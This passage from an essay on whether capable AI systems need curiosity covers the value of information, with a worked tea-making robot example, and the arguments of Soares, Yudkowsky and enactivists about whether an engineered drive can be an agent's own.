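Samuelson and Swinkels's ideal creature wouldn't need curiosity, and some writers on AI think a very capable machine wouldn't either. Nate Soares (2023), in *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, distinguishes three things people often confuse: curiosity we enjoy for its own sake, curiosity as a drive evolution gave us, and the behaviour that helps anyone figure out the world. A machine with difficult goals needs the behaviour, but not necessarily the drive or the enjoyment.

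Soares makes the same argument about survival. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee can work out that it will fail if it is run over, so it can stay off the road without any fear of death.

The useful part of curiosity is something that decision theorists call the *value of information*. It is the difference between how well you can expect to do if you find something out before acting and how well you can expect to do if you don't:

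VOI = E[max U(a, x)] − max E[U(a, x)]

U(a, x) is how well action a serves your goals if the unknown fact is x, and each max is over the available actions. You choose after learning x in the first term and before learning it in the second.

Suppose the kitchen robot has an hour to make as much tea as it can. Its kettle makes 6 cups an hour. The robot thinks an unfamiliar machine has a 30% chance of making 10 cups an hour and a 70% chance of making 2. If it has to choose without learning more, it should use the kettle, because the machine makes only 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 cups on average. If it could find out the machine's speed first, it would use whichever is faster and make an average of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2 cups. The information is therefore worth 7.2 − 6 = 1.2 cups.

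| What the robot could find out | Information gained | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the machine makes 10 cups an hour (30%) or 2 (70%) | 0.88 bits | 1.2 cups |
| Whether the machine makes 5 cups an hour (30%) or 2 (70%) | 0.88 bits | 0 |
| Whether the tile under the machine is white (30%) or grey (70%) | 0.88 bits | 0 |

A reward for information gain is the same for all three questions, but the value of information is above zero only for the one whose answer could change what the robot does.

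It also determines how much effort the robot should spend on a test. A 6-minute test leaves 54 minutes for making tea, or 0.9 × 7.2 = 6.5 cups, so it is worth doing. A 12-minute test leaves time for only 5.8 cups, fewer than the robot would make by just using the kettle. With ten hours of work ahead, even the 12-minute test would be worth doing, since the robot would make about 71 cups instead of 60. One commenter on Soares's essay similarly explains that young animals are more curious than old ones because they have longer to benefit from what they learn.

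An agent might even learn to explore without calculating the value of exploring. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025), agents trained only to maximise ordinary reward, with no bonus for exploring, still learned to seek information when their worlds had recurring patterns and they could remember what they had seen. They stopped exploring when the experimenters removed either the patterns or the memory.

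### Where the calculation gets its questions

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, considers the objection that people often find valuable things that no calculation would have told them to look for. For example, someone might poke at an odd patch of dirt for no reason and find buried treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a machine could notice that such finds happen and adopt a policy of looking for them. It might always investigate strange squawking in the bathroom, and investigate discoloured ground whenever that takes little effort. They add that human curiosity is poorly tuned, since people enjoyed stories about Thor throwing lightning bolts, but students find the far more useful physics of lightning boring.

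That is a good reply, but it leaves a harder problem. The robot can calculate that the colour of the tile is worthless only after it has thought of the tile. It could ask about endless other things, and calculating the value of each would take forever, which is the relevance problem again. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, describe human surroundings as open-ended, with practically unlimited possible actions and observations, and they see curiosity as one of our adaptations to this. The robot needs a quick way to pick out which questions to evaluate. A policy about squawking and dirt can provide one, but then it does much the same job as a drive.

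Another commenter on Soares's essay asks how a machine would become such a good planner. The kitchen robot needed a sensible estimate, in its case 30%, before it could calculate anything, and a beginner doesn't have one. A curiosity reward lets a system practise before it knows enough to plan. This seems right for a robot that starts with no knowledge, but much less so for a system that starts with most of what people have written.

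Machines also lack some of the limitations that make curiosity useful to animals. The first commenter points out that a kitten has to learn to pounce by playing because nobody can copy a grown cat's brain into it. A robot cat could load the skills of earlier robot cats. A large group of robots could do without individual curiosity if each kept testing a different theory and they all shared the results.

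### Exploring for a purpose and for its own sake

For a planner of this kind, the value of information depends on its goals. If somebody asked the kitchen robot to match a broken floor tile, the tile's colour would matter and the tea machine wouldn't. Value of information is therefore a very good answer to the selection question for a system that already has goals, but it can't determine which goals are worth having. It also doesn't require the system to have anything at stake, since the calculation works equally well for an animal that needs food and a machine told to make titanium cubes.

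An agent that explores only to serve another goal will also stop once exploring no longer helps. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to work with. It might use up one galaxy trying every plausible recipe once. When further improvements became tiny, it would switch to the best recipe and eat nothing else until the end of time. This would be the right strategy for its goal, but most people would find it boring, which suggests that we value discovery for more than its results.

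An agent that values learning for its own sake can favour a theorem about knots over one about primes even when neither will ever be useful, while an agent that only wants cheesecake would ignore both. But the curious agent has no other goal to correct it when it settles on something silly. A planner that spends a year arranging cutlery has made a mistake by its own standards, but the curious agent could do the same without making one, as long as it was still learning.

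### A copy of evolution's solution

One reading of these findings is that an engineered curiosity reward copies a solution that evolution found for creatures with something to lose, and that it works only in similar circumstances.

This would explain some of the failures. Hunger, fear and tiredness interrupt an animal's curiosity, so an animal fascinated by television static would still leave to eat. An engineer who uses a curiosity reward alone has copied only part of this system. The boxes experiment shows how much the balance between curiosity and other needs matters, because some rewards made the agent open boxes even more often than the best reward did, and it then ate less.

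But the same experiments weaken the claim that curiosity has to come from stakes. Each simulated bird lived for exactly 10,000 steps, however many worms it ate, so none had anything at stake. The search still produced a taste for variety, just by keeping the rewards that led to high scores. In nature, too, selection favours leaving descendants, which isn't the same as staying alive; Pacific salmon, for example, die after they spawn.

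Enactivists can answer that a person wrote the score for the birds, whereas in nature organisms either maintain themselves and reproduce or don't, and nobody scores them. That difference is real, and without living things there may well never have been any curiosity. But this explains only how curiosity began, and doesn't show what it needs to work now.

### Whose curiosity it is

The second reading is that we can conclude very little from a drive's origin. On the selection question, we can find out whether a curiosity reward works by trying it. The rules that Alet and colleagues found in one simulated room also worked for bodies with quite different senses and movements. The mix that Gruaz and colleagues tested still worked in very different mazes, and neither result depended on the agents having ancestors.

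Where a drive came from also doesn't show whether it is the agent's own. People didn't choose to be curious, and they don't feel bound by evolution's reasons for making them so. A commenter on Soares's essay says the same about not wanting to die, and adds that having a million offspring wouldn't make death any more welcome. Curiosity can even work against survival. Gruaz and colleagues mention an experiment in which people risked an electric shock to learn the secret of a magic trick. It would be strange to tell these people that their curiosity wasn't their own because it had evolved.

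Enactivists hold that an animal's hunger is its own because the animal would die if it never acted on that hunger. This argument is much weaker for curiosity. An adult who lost all interest in magic tricks, knots and novels would probably live just as long. If that person's curiosity was nonetheless their own, an enactivist can't dismiss a machine's curiosity merely because the machine would survive without it.

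The enactivist could instead say that human curiosity is connected to the other things a human has at stake. This is plausible, and none of the agents in these experiments has anything similar. On this view, whether an agent has concerns depends on the whole system, and a better curiosity reward wouldn't change that.

A drive that started as a means can also become an end. This is roughly what happened in humans, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it could happen in a machine that people rewarded for exploring early in its training. They think many machines would later replace the drive with a more efficient calculation if they could. If a machine had that choice and kept its curiosity, we would have fairly good reason to call the curiosity its own.

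A drive can be an animal's own even if the animal never chose to keep it, though. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a raccoon fiddling with a sealed container in the trash, and point out that approving of curiosity takes mental machinery beyond the curiosity itself. The raccoon has presumably never considered whether it ought to be curious, but anyone would still say the curiosity is its own.
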